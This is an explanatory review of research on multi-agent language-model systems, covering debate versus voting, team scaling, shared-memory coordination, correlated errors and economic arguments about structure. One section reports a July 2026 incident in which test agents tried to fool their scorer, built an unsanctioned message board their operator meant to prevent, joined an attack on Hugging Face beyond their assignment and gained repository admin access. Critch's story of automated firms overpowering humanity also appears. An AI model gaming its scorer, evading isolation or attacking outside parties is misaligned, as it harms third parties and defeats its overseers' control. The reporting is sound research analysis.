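In experiments by Choi and colleagues (2025), five agents answered a question independently and then debated it, so a vote on their opening answers can be compared directly with the debate that followed. *PACE*, a re-analysis of nine studies (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), averaged the results over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, the debate 71.5 percent, and a majority vote on the five opening answers 74.7 percent. The vote also takes less computation because it skips the debate.

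Whether debate raises or lowers accuracy depends on how agents react to disagreement. Let p be the share of agents that are currently right, r the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer in the next round, and w the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. In *PACE*'s model, the expected share changes by

(1 − p) × r − p × w

This is negative whenever p is above r / (r + w). If r is 0.3 and w is 0.2, the threshold is 60 percent, so a group that starts at 70 percent falls to 65 percent after one round and keeps moving towards 60. A group that starts at 50 percent improves. The model assumes that r and w don't depend on how many of the other agents are right, so it leaves out the extra pressure of a large majority.

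Debate can also make unanimity a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 exam questions for three rounds. After debating, all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent answers. Overall accuracy was similar, at 56.7 percent for the debate and 58.1 percent for a vote among 16 independent answers, which used fewer tokens.

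A vote cannot help when each agent's share of the evidence points to the wrong answer. In another test, five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six criteria that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time. With divided evidence, a vote among five independent agents was right 7.7 percent of the time, and increasing the number of voters to 30 lowered this to 1.0 percent.

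Debate scored 18.2 percent here, better than voting but worse than picking a candidate at random. The agents could have solved the problem by sharing everything they knew, but all five did so in only 6 percent of cases. The messages may have lowered the score, since groups that received irrelevant messages from other questions scored 24.8 percent. When an agent's four peers all named the wrong candidate, the agent abandoned that candidate only 4.4 percent of the time in real debates, compared with 63 percent when the messages were irrelevant.

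### Which tasks gain from more agents

Answering exam questions is simpler than most work that developers give to groups of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied longer tasks that require tools, such as web searches or file editing. They compared five architectures:

- A single agent works alone.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
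- Decentralised agents debate and try to reach a consensus.
- Centralised agents work under a coordinator that divides the task and checks their results.
- Hybrid teams have a coordinator, but the agents can also exchange some messages directly.

The teams usually had three working agents. The researchers gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than a single agent. The revised study covers 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. The experiment is crossed, meaning that every available model ran in every architecture. Newer models have since replaced the ones it used.

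The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how much the success rate changed, in relative terms, with two kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | With a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Workbench: office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
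| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft: crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Debate worked best on office tasks (a 6 percent gain) and web research (a 9 percent gain). The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent, so the choice of task mattered far more than having a team.

Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to whether a task divides into separate parts. In financial research, one agent can read company filings while another looks for regulatory news and a third studies a firm's operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team split this into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages used up steps that the agents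 needed for planning.

They call their most robust finding a capability ceiling: extra agents bring little benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The statistical support is weaker than they suggest. Their regression represents the ceiling as an interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents. The interaction's p-value is 0.004 in the basic analysis but 0.105 after allowing for similarities between results on the same benchmark. They cite the coefficient that remains significant as confirmation, but it shows only that systems do better on tasks where single agents do better.

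They also report that the 45 percent rule fits 94 percent of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. But each score there comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A single agent that gets lucky is more likely to score above 45 percent and also makes the team look worse by comparison, so some of the predicted pattern would appear by chance.

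### Errors with and without a coordinator

The study's best-known figures are error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from the text agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The factors are not ratios of wrong answers. Single agents failed on 53.4 percent of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have had only 1.9 times as many failures.

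The actual failure rates were 63.0 percent for independent agents, or 1.18 times the single agent's rate, and 53.7 percent for agents with a coordinator, or 1.01 times. The coordinator removed most of the added failures from working separately, but the team was still no more successful than one agent. The coordinated team also needed 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

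Separate work can reduce or multiply mistakes, depending on how the system combines the outputs. If three agents independently answer the same question and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. If each instead does a different part of a task and all three parts must be correct, the result is right only 34 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues' independent agents had no vote to correct their mistakes, so their poor results are not evidence against the independent voting in the cascade example.

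*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses what a coordinator can add when agents work on separate parts. If each of n agents makes a mistake with probability p, and the coordinator finds a share d of mistakes, then

P(failure) = 1 − [1 − p(1 − d)]^n

Without checking, the chance that the whole task fails is at most n times the failure rate of a single part. If three agents each have a 30 percent error rate, a coordinator that catches three quarters of mistakes lowers the chance of failure from 66 to 21 percent. The paper treats the ratio between Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2 and 4.4 as qualitative support for this formula, but the formula concerns failed tasks and those figures measure something else.

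### Predicting the best architecture

Kim and colleagues used their results to predict how systems would perform in cases left out of the calculation. Their full regression explained 37 percent of the variation in success rates. One that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 percent, so the measurements of how agents coordinated added little.

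The regression was better at ranking architectures. It identified the best one in 87 percent of held-out cases, compared with 54 percent for a rule based only on model capability and 20 percent expected from random choice. However, the held-out cases came from the same benchmarks as the cases used to fit the regression. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it has difficulty predicting success rates on a benchmark it has not been fitted to.

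They also tried it on three newer models doing web research. The models had the same capability score, so the prediction was the same for each.

| Architecture | Predicted success | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Decentralised | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Centralised | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
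| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

Every time, the equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but it never did. The equation also predicted that a single agent would beat a team with a coordinator, but the team won with all three models. Some individual predictions were close, but the average error over the whole table was 7.7 percentage points, which is too large to choose between architectures that differ by only a few points.

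### Later tests

*PACE* re-analysed 18 of Kim and colleagues' comparisons and found that teams with a coordinator were on average 4.2 percentage points less successful than single agents. The re-analysis confirms their arithmetic but adds no new data. Across eight of the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined, communicating groups did worse on average than independent sampling or another comparison with matched resources. But six of the nine were sceptical audits, so they are not a fair sample of all research on agent teams.

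In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens for tasks that required combining facts from several sources. Single agents matched or beat the teams across three model families, except when the researchers made it hard enough for the models to use the text they were given. Tran and Kiela also argue on theoretical grounds that a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so passing summaries between agents can lose information but not add any.

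But an agent may fail to use information it has. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes opposing work by Meyerson and colleagues, who completed a million-step task without error by giving each step to a separate agent. It also cites a proof by Tang and colleagues that teams' advantage grows with a task's length and breadth. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to differences in what researchers count and hold equal.

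The best team size also varies. Kim and colleagues found that teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent, though token use doesn't measure quality.

Teams can keep improving at much larger sizes if agents pass messages differently. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), performance continued to improve up to 128 agents when agents posted findings to a common store instead of reporting to a coordinator. Other designs in the same experiments showed the diminishing or negative returns that Kim and colleagues had reported, which the paper attributes to agents having to read too many messages. When agents had a 20 percent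 chance of dropping out, a team that sent every result through one coordinator also lost more than half its score, because the other agents could not continue without it.

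## Indirect links through shared memory, shared tools and common models

The 128-agent teams posted their findings to a common store built for that purpose. But agents can also affect one another through a store that nobody intended for communication, even if they don't know other agents exist.

### Traces in a shared place

In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word stigmergy for coordination through marks in a shared medium. His example was termites, which respond to what other termites have built and so need no messages from them. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) lists the theorist Francis Heylighen's four parts of stigmergy: an agent that acts, a medium in which traces last, the trace itself, and a rule that connects the trace to later actions. Because that rule is part of each agent's response rule and only the medium is part of the interaction structure, a shared medium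 links agents only if some of them leave traces in it and others react to those traces.

A trace can guide agents by its amount, as when ants follow the path with the most scent, or by its kind. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) describes AI agents that coordinated on a public wiki through labels, with different labels prompting different actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes shared documents, code repositories and task queues among the more ordinary media for language models. Programmers have long deliberately built systems that coordinate this way. *CodeCRDT* (2025) traces the idea to Linda, a 1985 system in which programs worked together through a shared memory.

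### A store that looked private

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would use such traces without any hint that other agents were present. In each run, four agents received short arithmetic tasks, and two of them needed each other's result. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34), and its partner had to do the same for 659838 (39). Both had to report the product, 1326, but neither had the other's number. The agents could save and read notes in a store that the prompt described as part of their own workspace.

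With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the run went as follows:

1. All four agents listed the contents of the store and found it empty.
2. Each saved its own result. The two partners used the labels C_A and C_B, which appeared in their tasks.
3. The partners listed the contents again and saw each other's labels.
4. Each read the number it lacked, checked the store once more and submitted 1326.

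The researchers then gave each agent a private store that looked exactly like the shared one. Both partners had submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs with the shared store, but they never did with private stores. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and saw the number of successful runs fall from 47 to zero.

The agents needed a shared store to succeed, but having one did not guarantee success. The table gives results for nine models in the original version as percentages of valid runs.

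| Model | A partner saved a note | An agent read another's note | Both partners were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69% | 53% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 100% | 92% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2% | 0% | 0% |

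The models differed mainly in whether they saved their intermediate results. In 493 of the 501 runs where an agent saw someone else's note in a listing, an agent went on to read one. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely saved their own results, but when the researchers put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 of 50 runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in all 50.

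The partners all looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, so they usually found the missing number only if they looked again. The prompt told them to "check your workspace again before submitting". Removing this clause cut the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's note from 50 to 1, in both versions of the experiment. The agents saved fewer notes, and none of them listed the store again after its partner had saved one. The clause looks routine, but removing it changed the agents' response rule, though not their objective.

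This part of the study tested each of three models with both shared and private stores. In the original version, sharing the store raised the success rate by 98 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 32 points for GPT-5.4 mini, but did not raise it for Claude Sonnet 5. The effect of sharing therefore differs between agents, as the joint thesis predicts. Every model failed with private stores, but this supports the fixing thesis only trivially, because the partners had no way to get the missing number.

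The exact rates depend on the wording. When the second researcher wrote new tasks and prompts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs. Agents could also see from the task labels what to look for, which might not be true in ordinary work. The results don't show that any agent meant to communicate. Abrahamsson and colleagues measured whether information passed between agents, and an agent that saves a note may only be keeping it for itself.

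### The changing state of a shared tool

An agent can also affect others by changing how a tool works for them. Each request from the eleven coding agents on one rate-limited account did this by using up part of their shared limit. Other changes last longer. Suppose two coding agents share a development environment. One upgrades a library for its task, and the other's tests start to fail. The second agent restores the old version, which breaks the first agent's work. They can keep undoing each other's changes without either learning that another agent is causing the problem.

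A shared store can fail in a similar way when agents treat it as their own memory. In the second researcher's reworded version, GPT-5 nano agents read notes by name and never listed the store's contents. They received another agent's value 76 times. In 61 of these cases, the agent had saved its own note under that name and another agent had then overwritten it. No pair found the right answer. An agent that trusts its own notes has no obvious reason to suspect such a value, although one GPT-6 Astra agent did. It had saved 52, read back 77, decided the stored number was wrong and submitted 52.

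Running copies of one model probably makes these accidents more common, because copies tend to choose the same names. The GPT-5 nano agents often used "calc" and "temp". The note that changed from 52 to 77 was labelled "eighth_term", a name that two GPT-6 Astra agents had each chosen for a different sequence. A store that automatically keeps each agent's labels separate would prevent this. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend such separation and advise operators to log what agents write, but an operator can do neither if someone else owns the tool. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents from different organisations can interact in ways that no single organisation's controls can reach.

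### A common model

Agents that share no place or tool can still make the same mistakes if they run the same model. Although the model is part of each agent, sharing it is a property of the group.

Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

M = 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

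If their errors always coincide, five votes are worth no more than one, and the majority is right 80 percent of the time. In between, suppose that all five give the same answer as a single voter would in a share c of cases, and answer independently in the rest. The majority is then right with probability

c × 0.8 + (1 − c) × 0.942

With c at 0.6, this is about 86 percent. Adding voters barely helps, because even an unlimited number would reach only 88 percent.

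If voters' errors always coincide, a majority vote is as accurate as a single voter, but other patterns of error can make it less accurate. Suppose each voter is always right on three quarters of the questions and right only 20 percent of the time on the remaining quarter, where something misleads most of them. Each voter is right 80 percent of the time overall, but the majority is right on only about 6 percent of the misleading questions and so 76 percent overall. To predict how well a vote will work, we need to know how the errors are distributed over questions as well as how often each agent errs.

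*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

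The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they are wrong together and isn't the same quantity as c in the voting example. It matters, though, for votes with more than two options. If two of five voters are right, the right answer wins when the other three choose three different wrong answers but loses when they all choose the same one.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. On the Hugging Face data, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same architecture about 8 points more often, other things being equal. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size where they had the data. A model from Google and one from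 the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the Helm questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Part of this pattern may come from the questions, because accurate models fail mainly on the hardest ones, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. If the answer key were wrong, every model that gave the true answer would also be counted as sharing an error. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

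Shared errors also make it harder for one model to check another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. The overstatement was often larger for models from the grader's own company. A coordinator that runs the same model as its workers may therefore catch fewer of their mistakes than its own accuracy would suggest.

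### Why each user may still prefer the common model

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can lower the overall quality of their decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each would otherwise use.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one person from a pool with one outstanding candidate, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's own reviewers identify the candidate 70 percent of the time, independently of the other firm's reviewers. An algorithm available to both firms identifies her 85 percent of the time, but if it misses her for one firm, it misses her for the other too. The table gives the chance that the first firm named in each row hires her.

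| | Firm B uses its reviewers | Firm B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses its reviewers | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| Firm A uses the algorithm | 55.3% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each firm's chance of hiring the candidate falls from 45.5 to 42.5 percent. This is another prisoner's dilemma. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 91 to 85 percent, because the second firm no longer assesses her independently. The best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own reviewers, which gives her a 95.5 percent chance of being hired.

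Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a larger job market with real CVs and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, 75 percent would get none.

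However, these figures don't measure error. If every firm judged applicants perfectly, the rankings would also be identical and 75 percent would again be left out. Applicants may gain from monoculture on average. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that about the same number of people get jobs with or without monoculture, but that with it, those who receive offers have more to choose from.

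A common model can also help agents that need to act alike, such as drivers who must all keep to one side of the road. But sharing a model makes coordination hard to interpret from outside. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* notes that such agents may appear to coordinate simply because they have the same default actions.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test built a network that their operator had meant to prevent. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it.

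OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. But the agents installed software through a common package repository, which did not hide one user's activity from the others. By mistake, many agents had received impossible tasks, and some of these agents looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. While doing so, they noticed traces that other agents had left in the repository just by using it. One agent then began leaving messages there on purpose.

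Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR, their main aim seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked.

A shared objective explains some of this, since agents with impossible tasks would all have benefited from a general way to fool the scorer. But some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because it would help the board's research and because they were inclined to help their "peers". An OpenAI researcher suggested that training in other settings might have given the agents a habit of collaborating, which nobody had asked for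 in this test. METR did not investigate this possibility.

About 95 percent of the agents were also copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined it. They may have followed one another, or they may have reacted to the same messages in the same way because they were nearly identical. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

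A structure emerged on the board. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. The agents also adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting one another's use of shared infrastructure, much as Ostrom's fishers made rules about who could fish where. These signals did not prevent all conflicts.

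The account covers only agents that used the board, so it can't explain why most of the tens of thousands of agents didn't use it. The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, and it expects that some errors remain. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The number of messages is therefore more reliable than the description of motives.

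### Agents that choose their contacts

In experiments on network formation, agents explicitly choose their links. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a network began with four connected members and grew to 350. Each newcomer saw 50 randomly chosen members and picked three as contacts. The prompt listed each member's number of connections and, in most versions, one social trait, such as age group or political orientation. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout made the choices.

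When the agents knew only how many connections each member had, all four models mostly chose the best-connected members. When they also knew a trait of each member, they tended to choose members who shared their own, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured this with a score r that is 0 for random mixing and 1 when every link joins members with the same trait. For two equally well-connected groups, the fraction of links that stay within a group is (1 + r)/2, so a score of 0.8 means that 90 percent of links do.

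Political orientation divided the networks most, and gender and education divided them least. GPT-4o mini had scores near 1 for almost every trait, while Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest average, with a low score for gender but a high one for politics. After correction for multiple comparisons, GPT-4o mini differed significantly from Gemini and Llama on this measure, but no other pairs did. Men chose women more often than women chose men, so women had more connections.

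These models are old, and the prompt gave them little information besides popularity and a trait. Existing members also could not choose who connected to them. But *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern in an experiment that used data from real networks. Similarity had the strongest influence on whom agents chose, across all datasets and models, and popularity came second.

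In the averaging model, choosing popular contacts would create influential hubs, and choosing similar contacts would create clusters that are slow to agree. If agents also preferred contacts that run the same underlying model, they would get second opinions from the agents most likely to share their errors. Neither experiment tested this.

### When the structure is a result

The formula for a crossed experiment treats the outcome as Y(s, a), where researchers choose both the structure s and the agents a. When agents make their own links, s depends partly on a. If o stands for the links that the operator makes possible and g for the way agents use these opportunities, then s = g(o, a) and the outcome is

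Y(g(o, a), a)

Replacing the agents now changes the outcome through both the links they form and how they use those links. Comparing groups that happened to form different networks can't separate the two effects.

The experiments with the shared store show how easily this could mislead. A link formed when one agent read another's note. In the original version, no pair succeeded in any of the 414 valid runs without a link, while many succeeded in runs with one. But the links existed because some models saved their results and looked again, so these figures alone don't show that the links caused the whole difference. Abrahamsson and colleagues could separate the causes because they also used private stores to make links impossible and supplied the missing numbers themselves.

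The same reasoning applies to networks. Ilami and Heydari drew the links in their six games themselves, so differences in outcomes between the networks can be attributed to structure, at least for the agents they tested. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiments, the agents built the networks, so the network is itself an outcome. If groups of GPT-4o mini later made worse decisions than groups of Gemini, their more divided network might be the cause, or the model might be worse at making decisions. Researchers could find out by running each model in the network the other built.

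The opportunities o can still count as an independent cause as long as the operator controls them. For example, OpenAI's choice of repository made the July board possible before any agent had used it. But some agents later gained administrator access to that repository, which gave them partial control even over its settings.

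## Arguments that structure decides whatever the agents want

If agents can change their surroundings, it is harder to argue that the surroundings decide everything. Economists and AI researchers have still described three ways in which a group's result could stop depending on what its members want. Constraints can rule out most of the results otherwise possible, selection can remove the agents that behave differently from the rest, and agents with very different objectives can all have reason to take the same action. Each would support the fixing thesis if it held in general, but each relies on premises that often fail.

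### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that people will buy less of a good when its price rises even if they choose irrationally. Suppose that many shoppers each have 100 dollars to spend on bread at 1 dollar a loaf and milk at 1 dollar a pint. Each picks at random among the combinations that use up the money, so on average they buy 50 loaves. If the price of bread doubles, the shoppers still choose at random, but nobody can afford more than 50 loaves, so the average falls to 25.

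This argument depends on the shoppers' choices being spread over the available options. If shoppers buy as many loaves as before, or as many as they can afford if that is fewer, the average falls only to 37.5. If every shopper wants exactly 20 loaves, the average doesn't fall at all, because everyone can still afford the 40 dollars that 20 loaves now cost. How much a higher price changes purchases therefore depends on how shoppers choose within their budgets.

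### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in a double auction with programs that made random bids and asks. In a double auction, buyers call out bids, sellers call out asks, and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an ask. The market's efficiency is the total gain from its trades as a share of the largest possible gain. Once a rule stopped the programs from trading at a loss, efficiency rose to nearly 100 percent. Gode and Sunder concluded that this efficiency came largely from the auction's structure, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

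An invented market shows why the rule has such a large effect. One buyer values an item at 100 dollars and another at 30. One seller can supply the item at a cost of 10 dollars and another at a cost of 80. The best result is a single trade between the first buyer and the lower-cost seller, which creates a gain of 90 dollars. The other two should not trade, because their trade would lose 50.

Suppose two buyers and two sellers meet in random pairs, name random prices up to 100 dollars, and leave once they have traded. A rule against trading at a loss limits buyers to random bids between zero and their value, and sellers to random asks between their cost and 100. Without the rule, all four eventually trade. The items are worth 130 dollars in total to the buyers and cost the sellers 90 in total, so the gain is 40 dollars whoever trades with whom, and efficiency is 44 percent.

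| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain from a trade | Chance of a trade when they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 45% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 10% |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 7% |
| 30 | 80 | −50 | 0% |

The pair with the most to gain now trades first 72 percent of the time, after which the rule allows no other trade. Otherwise, the other two profitable pairs both eventually trade, and the total gain is again 40. The average gain is 76, so efficiency rises from 44 to about 85 percent, even though no trader is trying to gain anything. The rule blocks the trade that would destroy value. It also favours the most valuable trade, because a large gap between value and cost leaves more room for a random bid to exceed a random ask. A real double auction strengthens this effect by giving priority to the highest bid and the lowest ask.

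### What the no-loss rule assumes

The argument's weak point is that it treats the no-loss rule as part of the structure. To enforce this rule, an auctioneer would have to know what the item is worth to each buyer. Experimenters know this because they assign the values themselves, but an auctioneer in an ordinary market doesn't. A buyer who has 100 dollars and values an item at 30 can bid 60. She usually doesn't because she wants to avoid losing money, which is itself an objective, though a very modest one. The experiment therefore shows that an auction can be efficient with very little self-interest, but not that motivation makes no difference.

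*Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the 1993 results and shows that they depend crucially on a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the auction's procedure. This is compatible with the view that structure decides outcomes, but it means that "a double auction with a no-loss rule" is too vague a description of the structure that produces these results.

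The argument is also much weaker for prices than for efficiency. In 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that average prices among random traders come close to the competitive price only under some conditions of supply and demand. For example, suppose ten sellers each have a cost of 50 dollars and five buyers each value the item at 100. If sellers want to make money, those without a buyer will keep undercutting the others until the price is about 50. Random sellers don't undercut anyone. If they and the buyers follow the no-loss rule and split the difference between bid and ask, the average price is 75. All five buyers get an item in both cases, so the market is fully efficient, but with random traders the buyers keep only half the gain.

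Even so, models with random traders can explain some results that standard theory doesn't. In theory, a price ceiling above the competitive price has no effect, but in laboratory experiments it does. If the market in the last example has a ceiling of 80 dollars, the average price among random traders falls from 75 to 65, because the ceiling removes the highest bids and asks. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) found that a model with random traders accounts for many, though not all, of the differences between the experiments and the theory.

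More capable traders can make a market less efficient. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* reports that restricting smart traders' freedom made the market more efficient, the opposite of its finding for random traders. One possible reason is that a smart trader can refuse a profitable deal in the hope of a better one. In the four-trader market, the first buyer might hold out for a price of 15 and the cheaper seller for 95, and they would never trade. No-loss rules don't prevent this, because they forbid losing trades but don't require profitable ones. Nearly thirty years after the original experiment, Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, concluded more narrowly that some important market outcomes are robust while others are sensitive to the traders' intelligence.

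### Survival of the profitable

Becker's shoppers and Gode and Sunder's traders stay in the market however they behave. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian considered markets in which unsuccessful firms disappear. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows the roads can predict where the travellers will be after a day's driving without knowing their plans. Similarly, an economist might predict what surviving firms will be like even if none of them tried to maximise profit or knew how to.

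The prediction holds only if firms differ in ways that affect their survival and each keeps behaving in much the same way over time. Conditions must also stay stable long enough for the unsuccessful firms to fail. Selection can only act on behaviours that firms actually try, so if no firm tries a behaviour that would let it survive, they all eventually fail.

Even when all this holds, selection acts on what firms do and has no direct effect on why they do it. If two companies make equally cheap steel and reinvest the same amount, they are equally likely to survive, even if one aims to enrich its owner and the other to pay for a hospital. Competition may force both to make cheap steel without determining how they spend the remaining money.

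### A walking group and an economy without people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) used selection to argue that AI could destroy humanity without any single agent being the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same outcome regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up.

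His main story is about a "production web" of automated companies:

1. Companies adopt AI software that does much of their managers' work. Those that don't adopt it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies trade with one another and, between them, produce everything they need. Software and robots replace nearly all their workers.
3. People receive plenty of cheap goods. This makes it hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm, and regulators can no longer follow what they are doing.
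4. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes who does what in two further versions, but all three end in the same way. In the second, software replaces engineers before managers. In the original, companies abandon the banks for being too slow. In the third, some banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules then lose business to countries with loose ones until the strict countries relax their rules or lose influence.

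According to Critch, competitive pressure in these stories works as a control loop, like a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold, whatever the reason. Competition would respond to slow production in a similar way, because a company that keeps its human managers loses customers and must then automate or shrink. An observer could therefore predict the trend towards automation without knowing which company will take each step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, commented (as tkgilbert) that roles such as producer and consumer explain the major decisions in such a process better than particular agents do.

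But a process that doesn't depend on who takes each step, or on what one agent wants, can still depend on what all the agents want. The walking group reaches the restaurant because most of its members want to eat there. If they all decided to see a film, the group would go to the cinema. Critch observes that it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade one person to leave. Similarly, one public-spirited driver in Braess's road network would make almost no difference, but 4,000 of them would cut the average trip from 80 minutes to under 65. To support the fixing thesis, a process would have to continue even if everyone's objectives changed. Critch's three versions don't test this, because the companies maximise production in all of them.

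The control loop may also be too weak to produce the outcome in the story. An otherwise enthusiastic reviewer of the post objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that automates too much.

### Could aligned firms compete and still serve their owners?

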